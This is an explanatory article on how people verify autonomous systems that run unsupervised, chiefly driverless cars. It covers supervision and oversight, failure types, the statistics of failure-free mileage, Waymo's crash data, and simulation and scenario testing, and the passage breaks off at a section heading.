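# Verifying autonomous systems that run without supervision, and the role of independent sensors

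## What it means for an unsupervised system to work as intended

Verification of autonomous systems is the branch of engineering that deals with the grounds people have for relying on machines and programs that make their own decisions, such as driverless cars, drones, inspection robots and AI software agents. Many of these systems run for long periods with nobody watching, which raises the question of what justifies saying that they work. This question rarely comes up for a machine with an operator at its controls.

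Engineers offer several kinds of evidence that an unsupervised system works as intended, including records of past operation, tests, mathematical proofs and programs that check the system as it runs. Another proposal relies on independent sensors, which are measuring devices that the system cannot alter and whose readings do not depend on it. Proponents argue that these sensors restore human oversight by keeping people informed of what the system is doing, so a system known to be working is never wholly unsupervised. Practice is still developing. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) reported in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* that a draft guide from the IEEE, the international engineers' association, was nearing completion after six years, and that it covers open challenges as well as recommended practices.

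### Autonomy, supervision and oversight

In the verification literature, autonomy means making decisions and acting on them without direct human intervention. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) treat this as the key aspect of autonomy in *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes autonomy in terms of goals, where a person tells the system what to achieve and the system decides how. An autonomous system need not be clever, but it must do more than run alone. Leahy and colleagues call an assembly-line robot automated rather than autonomous, even though it may run alone all night, because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict every move.

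*Supervision* means watching a system as it acts, with the power to intervene in time. An *unsupervised system* is one that decides and acts without supervision. Someone who follows a camera feed but cannot stop the machine is not supervising it, nor is someone who has a stop button but is looking elsewhere.

*Oversight* is wider. It means observing or reviewing a system's conduct, possibly afterwards and indirectly, whether or not a correction follows. An engineer who reads last week's logs exercises oversight, as does an accident investigator. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar distinction in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, but they use "supervision" to cover both control, which acts beforehand or in real time to prevent failures, and oversight, which detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives against future ones. They class an anomaly alarm as oversight because nobody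 attends to the system until the alarm sounds. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control, so an alarm cannot prevent harm if the person it reaches has no means of acting.

Fisher and colleagues give three reasons for running a system without a supervisor. Some places, such as nuclear sites, are too dangerous for people. Some decisions also cannot wait for a person. For example, a rover on Mars may be stuck in soft sand before a command arrives from Earth. Finally, supervision can be costly and tedious, since watching millions of cars or household robots would take an enormous staff.

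### Remote control, driver support and remote assistance

Some systems look unsupervised to a bystander but are not. Under remote control, a person makes the decisions from a distance, so the machine has no autonomy to verify. Under supervised automation, the machine does much of the work while a person watches. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale the car industry uses, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 2 car can steer and control its own speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over without notice. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, likewise distinguishes driver support features, which a human driver must continuously supervise, from automated driving systems, which do not rely on an attentive driver.

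The level describes the role that the designers gave the driver, and it does not change when the driver neglects that role. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the scale, discussed an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, checked for hands on the steering wheel, but a counterweight hung on the wheel could defeat the check. Some users left the driver's seat altogether, and their cars ran unsupervised.

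Level 4 is the clearest case of driving designed to be unsupervised. The system performs the whole driving task within its stated conditions. It also performs its own fallback, so if something fails or the trip cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop without waiting for a person. A Level 3 car can sometimes do this by pulling onto the shoulder, but its makers cannot guarantee it. On a bridge with no shoulder, for instance, the person in the driver's seat may have to take over.

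Many Level 4 vehicles still have a radio link to people. In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. Wendling gives the example of a double-parked van that blocks the lane, so the vehicle can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The vehicle signals the operations centre. If an employee there steers it around the van with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the vehicle counts as Level 3. With remote assistance, the employee sends instructions but the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, so it counts as Level 4.

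A remote employee's job title does not settle whether they are supervising a vehicle or assisting it. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote driving to include monitoring the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions, as well as steering or braking from afar. Its definition of remote assistance excludes any such intervention. An employee who watches one car's cameras all day, ready to stop it, is supervising that car even if the company calls the post "assistant". More commonly, the assistant waits for a request. The industry consortium AVSC (2023) describes the "triggers" for a request as circumstances beyond what the system was designed to handle. The weakness of this arrangement is that the vehicle has to detect the trigger. If it misclassifies a dangerous situation as ordinary, it sends no request, and the assistant does not find out about the danger.

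### Meeting a specification, and having the right one

Establishing that a system works requires a *specification*, a written statement of what the system must and must not do. *Verification*, in the strict sense, is checking that the system meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that the specification captures what people wanted. Engineers and regulators also use "verification" loosely, for the whole task of establishing that a system works as intended. A system can meet its specification and still not do what people wanted if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

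A claim that a system works as intended holds only for an *operating domain*, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. The car industry calls this the operational design domain. A car that its makers cleared only for dry motorways has not broken its specification if it performs badly on an icy lane, though someone would still need to find out why it was driving there.

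Writing the specification is hard. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Nobody can check that directly without putting unverified cars on the road for a very long time. Engineers therefore break the requirement down into reliability figures for the sensors, the control system and the mechanical parts, chosen so that together they satisfy the original requirement. Each step of the breakdown can lose part of that requirement, and Leahy and colleagues call for research into how to check that these breakdowns are correct and complete.

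When people make decisions, others expect them to act reasonably and can mostly recognize when they do. Turning that expectation into requirements for a machine is very difficult, especially when the requirements have to cover law, ethics and the habits of other road users.

### Three kinds of failure

The simplest way for a system to stop working as intended is for a part to break. Brakes wear down until the car no longer slows as quickly as its specification requires. Software parts fail too. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts federal investigators' finding that a diagnostic function could mistake a trivial rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut itself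 off, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds.

In other cases every part works as its makers intended and the system still misperceives the world. Suppose a pedestrian steps out with a low sun behind her, and the car's software fails to detect her in the glare. The camera and brakes work, and the diagnostics register no fault. The industry has separate standards for the two situations. BSI notes that the ISO 26262 series covers system failures, while the newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of a system's performance or from its intended function.

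The newer standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by an insufficient specification as well as those caused by misperception. In this third kind of failure, the system meets a specification that omitted something. For example, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's revised rules, defines the "minimal risk condition" that a driverless car should reach when it cannot go on as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops in front of a fire engine on its way to a fire can satisfy that definition. In August 2023, driverless cars belonging to the company Cruise blocked emergency responders in San Francisco.

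Real incidents can be hard to classify. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. Waymo later issued an update to help its cars interpret signals in a blackout. One could describe the update as fixing either a misperception or a specification that had not provided for a whole district of signals going dark at once.

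The distinction still affects what evidence can show. Worn brakes and missed pedestrians are departures from the specification, so a sufficiently thorough check against it could in principle find them. No such check can find a requirement missing from the specification, because the system can pass without meeting it. To find the omission, someone has to compare the system's conduct with what people wanted, and often nobody thinks of the missing requirement until the system has run into a situation where it matters. Leahy and colleagues write of "unknown unknowns", features of the world that designers did not anticipate and so could not model.

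### What disappears with the supervisor

A test driver in California has to watch the road, supervise the automated system and be able to take over immediately. When the system errs, the driver can often prevent a crash.

The driver also notices problems that the specification omits. A person who brakes because the car is edging towards a funeral procession has found such a gap, even without having read the specification. Until 2026, California required companies with testing permits to report each "disengagement" of the automated system. The definition covered cases in which the technology had detected a failure and cases in which safe operation required the driver to take over. In the latter, the driver's judgment could expose a problem that no diagnostic had flagged.

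Finally, a supervisor can witness failures and report them. Companies with a permit for full deployment did not have to file disengagement reports, and according to the California State Assembly, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) knew of driverless cars stranded in traffic only through social media and the news. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority used emergency calls to compile a list of such stops. It warned that the true number was probably far higher, since most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. That October, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had presented its video of the crash but paused it before the dragging began.

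California's rules of April 2026 replace disengagement reports with data on immobilisations, system failures and total miles. For test vehicles, companies must also report hard braking, defined as a loss of at least 3 m/s of speed, at a deceleration above 5 m/s² for half a second or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher. These figures are more uniform than drivers' judgments, and companies must now keep reporting after they move from testing to deployment. The figures are also narrower, since a braking threshold records a car that brakes hard for a shadow but misses one that fails to brake for a cyclist.

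### A shuttle as a worked example

One example is a driverless shuttle that travels a fixed route at 15 metres per second (54 km/h, or about 34 mph). It operates at Level 4. Nobody aboard can drive it, nobody watches it in real time, and a remote assistant can advise it only when it sends a request. The only safety requirement in its specification is that it must stop for any obstacle on its route. Someone still has to decide whether things like a child, a fallen branch or a plastic bag in the wind count as obstacles.

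The shuttle in the example is similar to real services but simpler, since it has no remote monitoring or remote driving. BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* provides for both in Level 4 vehicles that carry passengers or goods on predefined routes, though it provides for remote driving only under very limited conditions.

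## How much failure-free operation proves

The simplest evidence that the shuttle stops for obstacles is a long record of it doing so. A year without hitting anything is evidence that the shuttle is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how rare a failure its owners are trying to rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per mile, and events in one mile do not affect the next. The chance of completing one mile without a failure is 1 − r, and the chance of completing n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn).

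Let r be the highest acceptable failure rate per mile. If the true rate were r or worse, the probability of a failure-free run of n miles would be at most e^(−rn). Setting this bound to 5% gives rn = 2.996, so n is about 3/r. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system completes 3/r miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r.

A 95% confidence bound on the failure rate means that a system with a higher rate would get through the same test without a failure at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the system is safe. To work out that probability, someone has to judge how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

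If the shuttle's operator wants to show that the shuttle misses fewer than one obstacle per million miles, it needs about 3 million failure-free miles. A single shuttle running at 15 metres per second day and night covers about 294,000 miles a year, so this would take about ten years. Ten identical shuttles on similar routes could do it in one year.

Stricter safety standards take far longer to demonstrate. The US road fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles of driving without a death. For a flight-control computer that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, the same calculation gives 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

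### Test-driving to a human standard

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Google's fleet of 55 cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

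The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a test without deaths supports only the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that it was 20% lower than the human rate, for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

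| Claim to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

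If the cars really were 20% better, a test of 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting it. The last row shows the distance needed to raise that chance to 80%, which is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the imaginary fleet. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion.

The calculation treats the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At those rates, the minimum failure-free distance would be between 214 and 272 million miles. Kalra and Paddock acknowledged that an uncertain benchmark would require even more driving. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before putting cars on sale, and called for other methods, such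 as simulation and scenario tests, along with pilot schemes and regulations designed to change as evidence arrived.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aerospace engineers had faced a harder version of this problem two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is an average of one failure per ten billion hours, ten times stricter than the flight-control example above. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines.

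The two NASA researchers then examined ways to shorten the wait. One was the reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolates. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, that program would reach the required reliability only after programmers had removed 23 bugs, and the later bugs would very rarely cause failures. Across the six programs, finding the last necessary bug would take from about 45,000 to 680,000 years. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that nobody should base a safety claim for driverless cars on a falling trend in disengagements.

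Redundancy is another possible shortcut, but separate teams can make the same mistake. Suppose three teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

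Testing whether two versions fail independently runs into the original problem again. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can test a working lifetime of inputs quickly. About 1.3 years of testing could show that such a system meets the ten-hour requirement. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so this approach doesn't shorten its testing, or a car's. They wrote that engineers would have to either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up on confirming the original one by experiment.

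Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. They asked what an observer can predict from a failure-free record. Suppose the observer initially considers every failure rate equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, a machine has an even chance of completing another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of completing another billion.

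This result assumes that future conditions resemble past ones and that the observer has no other useful evidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would justify claims of higher reliability, but not high enough to meet the strictest requirements.

### Starting from prior evidence

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a system-safety mailing list, one of the researchers who revisited the RAND problem objected that no developer would build a vehicle without precautions that gave some confidence in it in advance. Bayesian methods quantify this confidence as a prior and update it as the miles accumulate.

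A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor who has to supply all of them will end up inventing some. When the data contain few or no failures, the invented probabilities can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version, *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, and the calculation finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them.

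In the paper's main example, a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that it has succeeded. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. This takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure.

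If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to rise from 1 to 9 against the car to 19 to 1 in its favour, a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than the RAND figure. The general formula for a failure-free test is

n = ln(required odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ (p − ε),

where p is the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out and ε is the company's target rate.

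The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the prior, so someone has to justify being 90% sure that an untried car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system that stops the vehicle could support this belief, since engineers can verify such a system more thoroughly than the machine-learning software that drives the car. Simulated miles and the safety record of similar products could also support it. If this evidence is misleading, the shorter road test will probably not reveal the error.

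The method has other drawbacks. With only this prior, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the car is safer than its original target. A death also increases the required mileage more than it would in a standard calculation. To claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the 90% assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with about a billion under commonly used priors. Finally, the worst case for the probability of meeting a safety bound is not the worst case for the expected number of deaths, so an assessor who reuses it to estimate deaths will be too confident.

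Successive miles may also not be independent, since a car that misreads a new road layout on Monday may misread it again on Tuesday. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where the assessor doubts this independence. Confidence in the bound can still grow after failures, but it takes more miles, and even more if the failures are consecutive.

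### What Waymo's fleet has shown so far

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. That total exceeds every figure in the injury and crash columns of the 2016 RAND table, but falls just short of the lowest figure in the deaths column, 275 million.

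Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets (not freeways) in the same areas. The human figures come from police crash reports and official mileage estimates, weighted towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. The table below gives results for all five areas, regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals from a Poisson calculation on those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

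| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

On these figures, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap for any of the three outcomes. The estimate for serious injuries is the least certain because there are so few of them, but even the low end of its range is a large reduction. Some narrower categories still have too little data. For instance, Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that is not statistically significant.

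The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the usual standard of evidence. The comparison is also rough, because the RAND benchmark covers every type of road and vehicle in the country. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious-injury crashes.

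The required distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting a halving of the death rate takes about 1.1 billion miles, although the formula is approximate when deaths are so few. Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 100 million in six months. At that pace, it would pass 1.1 billion around 2030 but need more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion required to detect a 20% improvement.

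The strong result for serious injuries makes a large reduction in deaths likely but does not prove it, because a system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo. Its researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers, the newest of which covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that this study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than among human drivers. Using the same approach in later releases, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction at 220 million. Each release includes the miles in the one before, so the results are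 not independent confirmations.

Insurance claims provide a partly independent check. Researchers from Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those from human driving. Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison partly answers the objection that Waymo's vehicles are newer and better equipped than the average human-driven car. To the objection that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from present road conditions, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone.

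Outsiders can download Waymo's data and repeat the crash comparison, but the mileage figures still come from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. Its results are consistent with the large drop in intersection crashes that Waymo found. This method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, so the paper does not replicate Waymo's main result.

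Any failure count also depends on somebody noticing the failures. Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, which can investigate inconsistencies. When a crash injures someone, the other people involved also have reasons to report it. But if a car runs a red light on an empty street, there may be no witness, and the trip can count as failure-free in a mileage record.

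### Updates, new cities and repeated faults

All these calculations assume that the system under test stays the same, but driverless cars receive frequent software updates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them. Waymo pools miles from all its versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group. It adds that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often pool data on systems from several manufacturers.

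Pooling works well for measuring the fleet's past effect on crashes, but it can hide a bad new release. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, which adds about 1.5% to its total. Suppose an update made its injury crashes ten times as frequent, raising them to nearly twice the human rate. After one week, the pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to only about 0.76 crashes per million miles, still 80% below the human rate. Waymo therefore decides whether to release new software using a separate *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

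Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's driving record can count toward a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy the 90% assessor. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no extra miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, or five weeks of Waymo's current driving. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, or ten months. At that rate, a company that updated its software every month could not complete either test on one version.

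The 80% result is odd because the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from scratch. This happens because the assessor had direct grounds for thinking the old version met an ambitious target, but has only weaker support for the new version, the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

The same calculation applies when a company takes its car to a new city. Human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so one city's result does not predict another's. None of the five areas has appreciable snowfall, so neither Waymo's record nor the human benchmark provides much evidence about driving in snow.

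There is also very little evidence at first in a new city. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) reported no crashes in Atlanta and declined to compare the city with its human benchmark because it had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 the cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, which Waymo shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

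A good average can also hide a recurring fault. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, although the figures do not assign fault, and in many of them a human driver may have hit the Waymo car. The average leaves out some faults entirely. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes involving contact with its vehicle, so it does not include violations in which nobody is hit, such as when its cars illegally pass stopped school buses.

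To rule out a specific fault, an assessor has to count the situations in which it could occur. Suppose that on one shuttle trip in 10,000, a child steps out with the sun low behind her. By the rule of three, the shuttle must handle 300 such encounters without a failure to show that it misses fewer than one child in 100. Those encounters would take about 3 million trips, almost all of which provide no evidence about this danger.

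## What simulations and staged tests show

A simulator can run 300 encounters in an hour between an autonomous shuttle and a child backlit by a low sun. On a closed track, a crew can push a child-sized dummy into the shuttle's path when the sun is low. Both methods produce rare situations on demand, but someone has to choose which situations to stage and show that they resemble real ones.

### From a route to a score

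Engineers call the method scenario-based testing. It starts with the operating domain, which for the shuttle is a fixed route, driven at up to 15 metres per second in the weather its operator allows. Testers then describe scenarios that could occur there, which are short sequences of events involving the vehicle and its surroundings, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. They find scenarios in crash records and recorded drives, and by asking people who know the route.

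Testers can vary each scenario's parameters, such as how far the shuttle is from the child when she appears, how fast she walks, how high the sun is and how wet the road is. A test case sets one value for each parameter. The testers run it and score the outcome against a rule from the specification, here that the shuttle must stop before it reaches the child.

Suppose the shuttle takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 m/s every second. It travels 7.5 metres before braking and 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs about 26 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it slows by only 4 m/s every second, it needs about 36 metres. If the child steps out 30 metres ahead and stays in the lane, the shuttle stops in time on a dry road but hits her on a wet one.

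A pass-or-fail result leaves out useful information, so testers often also record a measurement such as the remaining gap or the speed at impact. If the child appears 20 metres ahead on a dry road, the shuttle hits her at about 31 km/h. No software could avoid that collision given the shuttle's brakes and reaction time, so the testers have to decide whether it counts as a failure. They could compare the result with what an attentive human driver would have managed, or conclude that the shuttle should have been going more slowly past parked vans.

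### Ten billion cases

A simulated test with ten parameters, each with ten possible values, has ten billion possible cases. At ten seconds per case, one simulator would need about 3,200 years to run them all. Ten thousand simulators could finish in about four months, but two more such parameters would raise that to about 32 years. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) lists this rapid growth in the number of possible states among the main obstacles to choosing relevant tests for systems that use machine learning.

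Even ten billion cases would not be exhaustive. If testers vary the sun's height in steps of ten degrees, and glare blinds the camera only between 12 and 17 degrees, every case will miss the fault. Changing the parameters also will not produce an event that nobody wrote into a scenario, such as a district-wide power cut.

Testers can run fewer tests by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. With ten parameters that each take ten values, any two parameters have 100 combinations. Each test covers only one of these, so the testers need at least 100 tests, and known methods need fewer than 200. These tests find any fault that depends on two conditions. A fault that requires a particular sun height, road surface and walking speed together is much easier to miss, because 200 tests can cover at most 200 of the 1,000 combinations of those three.

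Testers can also use the score from each run to choose the next one. Suppose they want to find the shortest distance at which the child can appear without being hit by the shuttle. Testing every metre from 20 to 50 would take 31 runs. If they start in the middle and keep halving the range, they can locate the boundary to within a metre in five runs. Search programs also use scores to choose the next run, but they adjust many parameters at once, moving towards cases with smaller gaps.

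These searches are good at finding failures, but a search that finds none is weak evidence of safety. Halving works for braking distance because more room is always better. But image-recognition software can fail under isolated conditions. It might detect a child in a red coat and a child in a blue coat but miss one in a particular shade of orange, and a search has little to guide it towards that shade.

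A search also doesn't show how often failures would occur on the road. Testers estimate this by oversampling rare events, then weighting the results by how often those events really occur. Suppose they simulate 10,000 encounters with a child against a low sun, and the shuttle hits her in 50 of them, or 0.5%. If such an encounter occurs on one real trip in 10,000, these encounters would cause one collision per 2 million trips. Testers would have to simulate about 100 million ordinary trips to get the same number of encounters.

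Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then corrected the results for the extra danger. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The correction depends on knowing how common the danger is. If children actually step out against a low sun on one trip in 1,000, the shuttle's collision rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. Testers have to find the real frequency by observing streets.

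### When to believe a simulator

A simulated shuttle has to brake like the real one, which engineers can check by measuring stopping distances on a track. Its simulated camera images also have to cause the software the same difficulties as real ones. If the images leave out glare, the shuttle may detect a child in every run, but engineers can't tell from 10,000 successful runs whether it would do so when the sun is low.

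Simulated people are harder to get right because they have to react to what the vehicle does. Many simulations replay recorded traffic. If new software brakes earlier than the recorded vehicle did, a cyclist behind it still follows her original path and hits it from behind. The simulator reports a collision that a real cyclist would probably have avoided. Replay can also hide a collision, for example when the recorded cyclist swerves out of the way for a reason that no longer applies.

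The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same cases in simulation and in reality, then count the disagreements. A simulated crash that doesn't happen on the track wastes some of the engineers' time, but a simulated pass that turns into a real crash is much worse, because they may have approved the software based on that pass.

Fremont, Kim, Pant and colleagues (2020) compared simulations with track tests of a real driverless car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They looked for dangerous cases in a simulator and restaged a selection of the simulated cases on a test track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, so about one in fifteen was unsafe.

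In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a video-generating AI model as a simulator. Given the robot's movements, the model generates a video of what would happen next. The team checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of the control software and five tasks. The simulator accurately predicted how the versions would perform relative to one another, both in ordinary conditions and in conditions unlike the training data.

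Ranking versions correctly is enough for a developer choosing between two of them, but it doesn't establish how often either one fails. A simulator that reproduced only half of each version's real failures would still rank them correctly, but it would show each one failing half as often as it really does.

NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was studying simulation as a complement to track and road tests, along with ways to validate the simulators. It is also developing augmented-reality tests, in which a real vehicle drives on a real track among virtual objects. These can test the vehicle's real tyres and brakes without endangering pedestrians. But if the testers feed virtual pedestrians straight into the planning software, the test bypasses the cameras and cannot show whether they would have detected a real person.

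### Tests with a safety driver

Road tests avoid the problem of realism, but developers usually run the early ones with a safety driver who can take over when something goes wrong. The results therefore do not carry over directly to unsupervised operation.

When the driver brakes, nobody finds out whether the vehicle would have hit the pedestrian or braked by itself a moment later. Suppose the shuttle completes 3 million miles with a safety driver and no collisions. If the driver never intervened, that would be enough to show that the shuttle misses fewer than one obstacle per million miles. But if the driver intervened 40 times, and one intervention in ten prevented a collision, the shuttle alone would have had four collisions, or 1.3 per million miles, which is over the limit.

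Developers therefore reconstruct the missing outcomes by taking the recording up to the intervention, removing the driver's action and simulating what the software would have done next. Schwall, Daniel, Victor and colleagues (2020) did this for Waymo in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles in Phoenix, almost all with a trained operator at the wheel. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not intervened.

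Including the simulated contacts is more honest than reporting only the 18 that happened, but more than half the count then depends on a simulator's assumptions, including how quickly the other road users would have reacted. The operator's habits also affect the record, because a cautious operator who takes over early leaves a longer stretch to reconstruct, with more room for error.

Some abilities are hardly tested when a safety driver is on board. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble prevents the vehicle from bringing itself to a safe stop or responding to a collision on its own. To test these abilities, developers have to stage the fault on a closed track or let the vehicle drive without anyone at the wheel.

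### The US plan to test driving competencies

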